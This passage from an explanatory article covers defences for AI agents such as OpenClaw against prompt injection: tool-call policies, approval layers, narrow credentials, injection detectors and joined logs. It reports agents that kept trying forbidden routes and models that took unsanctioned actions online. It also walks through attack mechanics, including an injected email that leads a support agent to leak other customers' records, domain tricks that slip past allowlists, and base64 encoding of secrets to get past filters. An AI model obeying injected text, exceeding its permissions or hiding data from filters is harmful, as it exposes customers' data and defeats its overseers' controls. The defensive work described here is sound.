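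It doesn't test detection by a security team either, because nobody was there to respond. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautions that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Fifteen hours would give a person time to intervene if an alert came early and someone acted on it. Responses came late or not at all in the incidents at Hugging Face and OpenAI, so a company can't assume that someone will intervene in time.

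Haigh expects open-weight models with comparable hacking skills to appear during 2027. Anyone could run them without a vendor's monitoring, so companies have perhaps a year to arrange a response that covers nights and weekends.

### Automatic isolation and interrupted work

The fastest response is to let software disconnect the host. The price is interrupted work whenever the alert is false. Suppose a false isolation costs $200 in lost work, and disconnecting the host during a real attack avoids a further $50,000 of damage. Both figures are invented. Isolation is worthwhile on average if the chance that the alert is real exceeds

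200 ÷ (200 + 50,000) ≈ 0.4%.

About 0.2% of the command detector's alerts in the earlier example were real. That is below the threshold, so isolating the host on each alert would cost more than it saved. Contact with a known mining pool would be well above the threshold. If the agent runs a busy support desk and an interruption costs $5,000, the threshold rises to about 9%.

In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout makes the same point about hospitals and public services, where "the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack itself". Isolating an agent that sorts one person's invoices is much less disruptive, so its owner can do so on fairly weak evidence.

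The response software can also take less disruptive steps than full isolation, such as pausing the harness or blocking every outbound connection except the one to the log collector. A person can reverse either step in minutes. These options matter for an agent that answers public email, because an attacker who discovers what triggers isolation can keep the agent offline by sending the same message every morning.

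The trigger is hard to choose. Podala Narasimha considers a burst of refused tool calls a strong sign of injection. But Schiffer's home agents kept trying forbidden routes with no attacker involved. A burst of refusals therefore justifies a pause and a review of the conversation, but wiping the machine needs stronger evidence.

A stolen key remains valid after the host is disconnected. Podala Narasimha's kill switch is a single rehearsed action that revokes the agent's identity, shuts down its containers, applies a quarantine network rule and ends its sessions at the gateway. On a single virtual machine, the owner would block the network from the provider's side, revoke the agent's tokens from a different account, copy the disk and then rebuild. IMDA points out that OpenClaw by default keeps its logs in a temporary folder that the computer clears on restart, so rebooting before copying the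 disk may destroy the best evidence of what happened.

In a rehearsal, the owner should time each step and try a revoked token from another computer to confirm it no longer works. For a support agent, staff should also spend an hour of the rehearsal answering the email themselves.

Even a quick response comes after the attacker's first action. After AI models took unsanctioned actions online, the NCSC warned that relying on detecting such actions afterward would not be enough. The support agent sends its reply in a single message, so a control has to check the reply before it is sent.

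### Rules for tool calls

None of the three products could detect whose records the support agent was sending to whom, but a tool call contains that information. When the model requests a customer's details, the harness receives the tool's name and arguments, such as a customer number, before anything runs. A small policy program can then compare the request with the task. If the email came from customer 1182, the program permits a look-up of record 1182 and blocks look-ups of the other 39, without having to recognise the injected text as an attack.

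The policy program needs to get the customer number from a source the attacker can't write to. A sender's address alone isn't enough, because people can forge it. The company could require customers to log in, or have its mail system verify the sender's domain.

Writing the policy carefully makes a large difference. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested four kinds of policy against 33 variants of harmful tool calls.

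| Policy | What it checks | Harmful variants allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool allowlist | The name of the tool | 27 of 33 |
| Simple argument checks | The arguments too, but carelessly | 18 of 33 |
| Hardened argument checks | The arguments, with known tricks in mind | 6 of 33 |
| Task-bound permissions | Whether the user's request covers this call, and where confidential data may go | 1 of 33 |

A typical trick is to use a domain such as `badexample.com` to get past a rule that accepts any domain ending in `example.com`. A company that tests only more obvious attacks may never see the difference between the second policy and the third, and could believe the careless version is good enough.

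Aljumaily and colleagues also ran the strictest policy with two small open-weight models, in 156 attack episodes each. The models requested the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of episodes, and the policy let it through in 1.3% and 7.7%. These are good results for models that were so easily steered, but the attacks were fixed in advance and didn't adapt to the policy. The attacks that still got through in their simulations misused permitted actions, such as writing a false report or putting a phishing link in an email the user had asked for, and further argument checks wouldn't stop them.

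OpenShell offers a partial version of such a policy. A rule can specify which program may contact a destination and which kinds of web request it may make there. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Controls, Risks, and Posture Profiles* gives the example of withholding the DELETE method on GitHub's API so that an agent cannot use it to delete repositories. Some rules can also match the name of a tool.

Such rules apply to every task. With the ready-made Telegram setting, the agent can message any chat its token can reach, no matter who asked it to. In April 2026, NemoClaw's default list of approved services included Telegram and GitHub, according to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026), so a new user started with two services that could be used to send data to a stranger.

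NVIDIA acknowledges other limits. NemoClaw doesn't protect an agent started outside the managed path. In the usual set-up, the agent and OpenClaw's gateway run under the same user account inside the sandbox, so the agent can interfere with the gateway or imitate it, though the outer sandbox still contains both. NVIDIA also warned customers against using the early preview in production.

### Human approval for actions that can't be undone

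A policy can permit an unwise payment or deletion, so a person should approve any that can't be reversed. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a review of research on the OpenClaw agent, describes an emerging consensus in favour of combining mandatory approval for such actions with sandboxing and separated privileges.

An approval layer makes agents more resistant to attack in tests. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) ran 47 attack scenarios against OpenClaw. Depending on the model, OpenClaw alone resisted between 17% and 83% of them, and adding an approval layer raised the best result to 91.5%, or 43 of the 47. No configuration resisted even a third of the attempts to escape the sandbox, and preventing those is a job for the operating system. The paper does not test the approval layer with human operators in a working deployment, where people get tired and approve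 things they shouldn't.

Repeated requests make this worse. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves one harmful request in ten. An attacker who can make the agent submit 20 such requests has a 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88% chance of at least one approval. If the system refuses everything after three requests in the same task, the chance falls to 27%. In simulations by Aljumaily and colleagues with approval as the only control, a fully compromised model that kept submitting requests always got a severe action through. The simulated reviewers' error rates were assumptions, but the problem exists whenever reviewers can make errors and requests are unlimited.

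The number of approval requests for legitimate actions matters too. One of the simulated systems asked for approval of almost any change once the agent had read untrusted text. When added to the strictest tool policy, this cut the remaining harm by 62% but required 0.57 approvals per ordinary task. At that rate, a support agent that answers 200 emails a day would generate about 114 requests, and a reviewer would soon be approving them without reading them. It would be better to send routine replies without approval and hold only unusual ones, such as a reply that contains two customers' details or goes to an address that isn't on file.

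An approval should also cover as little as possible. When an agent tries to reach an unlisted destination, OpenShell blocks the attempt and asks the operator. According to NVIDIA, an approved destination stays open until someone destroys and recreates the sandbox. Approving a single web page on a large content network can therefore let the agent reach everything else on that network for months. Podala Narasimha's design ties each approval to the exact tool and arguments and makes it expire, so the agent can't reuse it for something else.

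### Short-lived, narrow credentials

A key that leaves the host in a chat message works until it expires or someone revokes it. If it expires after 15 minutes, an attacker who reads the message the next morning can't use it. An automated attacker may use it within seconds, so the key should also grant very little access.

The agent may not need to hold the real credential. IMDA recommends giving it a placeholder, which an outbound proxy replaces with the credential as each request leaves. OpenShell does this, but only for the destinations and paths that the credential is meant for. A prompt injection can still make the agent reveal the placeholder, but the placeholder is useless on the attacker's computer. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to insert the credential, so this doesn't work for programs that reject the proxy's certificate.

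The placeholder prevents theft of the credential but not its misuse. A steered agent can still send any request that the proxy will complete, so it can delete invoices if the credential permits that. Podala Narasimha suggests narrowing the agent's rights to those of the person it is working for. A junior clerk's request then can't open the finance director's files, even if the agent could open them for the director. This protects a company whose staff share one agent, but does little for a single owner whose agent has the owner's full rights.

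Microsoft also recommends requiring an administrator's approval for any app that asks for powerful permissions, and tracking such apps as their permissions change. These checks would help find an app that an attacker had authorised through the agent.

### Screening what the agent reads

Content screening is meant to remove injected text before it reaches the model. Typically, a small classifier checks each tool's output and drops anything that looks like an attacker's instruction. This takes little compute and requires no change to the agent, but detection rates vary widely.

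*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen detectors on three test sets. AgentDojo and τ-bench consist of tool outputs from simulated agent tasks, and BIPIA contains emails, tables and code. The detection rates below are for a threshold at which 1% of harmless texts set off a false alarm. The last column uses each detector's default threshold.

| Detector | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped |
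|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 69.1% |

PIGuard scores high on BIPIA but misses nearly all the AgentDojo attacks. Liu found that its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA texts, which largely explains the high score. PIGuard also gave the harmless message "Password updated." its highest possible attack score. Horizon-Labs did best on agent material because its developers had trained it on similar material. Buyers should therefore test detectors on outputs from their own agents, with and without planted instructions.

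Liu points out that even the best of these rates are upper bounds, because the attacks didn't adapt to the detector. Aljumaily and colleagues cite research by Nasr and others, who adapted their attacks to 12 recent defences and bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time. The attack success rates originally reported for many of those defences were close to zero.

Screening still has value against attackers who don't adapt. In Aljumaily and colleagues' test with fixed attacks, combining a detector with markings around untrusted text cut how often the larger model followed injected instructions from 86% to 0%, a better result than the strictest tool policy had with that model. Such a defence would stop an attacker who sends the same injected text to thousands of agents. An attacker targeting one company can rewrite the text until it passes, and the tool policy then has to stop the action.

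Alibaba Cloud sells screening for OpenClaw as part of its AI Guardrails service. According to its *OpenClaw integration guide*, a plug-in checks prompts before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user, looking for injection, sensitive data and malicious links. The link check could help against an injected link that leaks data through a chat app's preview, provided the service recognises the attacker's address as malicious.

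The plug-in runs on the agent host, inside OpenClaw's folder, and the guide includes a way to have the agent install it. An agent with the rights to install the plug-in presumably also has the rights to remove it, which would end the protection. The owner should therefore install it from another account and monitor whether it is still there. The service also needs its own entry on the outbound allowlist, because the plug-in sends prompts, answers, tool inputs and tool outputs to Alibaba Cloud's servers for checking. A company with confidential data has to decide whether to share all of this.

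The guide gives no detection or false-alarm rates. If a test message fails to trigger an alert, the guide suggests making the message more obviously harmful. That will confirm that the plug-in is connected, but not that it can detect the less obvious messages real attackers will send.

### Joining the agent's log to the machine's

A screening alert is much easier to judge when the investigator can see what the agent did next. Sysdig AI Defense, for example, combines the harness's record with the kernel's. A company can build a simpler version by giving each task an ID number and writing that number into every log that can hold it. For the support agent, the result might look like this (invented values).

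| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Harness | Task 4812 starts: email from customer 1182 |
| 10:02:14 | Tool gateway | Task 4812: 40 customer records requested |
| 10:02:14 | Host sensor | Agent's process connects to the customer database |
| 10:02:19 | Tool gateway | Task 4812: reply to customer 1182, with details of 40 customers |
| 10:02:19 | Firewall | 12 KB to the approved mail service, allowed |

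The sensor and firewall entries don't include the task number, so the company has to match them by time and process, which becomes guesswork on a busy host. The first, second and fourth entries are enough to reveal the attack, and a simple rule that limits each task to one customer would catch it. Applying that rule at the gateway before the reply is released would prevent the records from leaving.

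Podala Narasimha goes further and wants the request, the model's calls, the tool calls, any approval and the resulting change in one continuous trace. OpenShell can supply part of this because, according to NVIDIA (2026), it logs each refused connection with the destination, the program responsible and the reason. The email attack would not appear in those logs because every connection was allowed, so the company also has to keep records of permitted actions.

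The combined log contains a lot of sensitive text, including customers' emails and possibly passwords that someone pasted into a chat, so the company should remove known secrets before storage, limit who can read the log and delete old entries. Filters miss some secrets. NVIDIA warns that NemoClaw's pattern matching doesn't detect secrets encoded in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and an agent can encode a secret this way with one short command.
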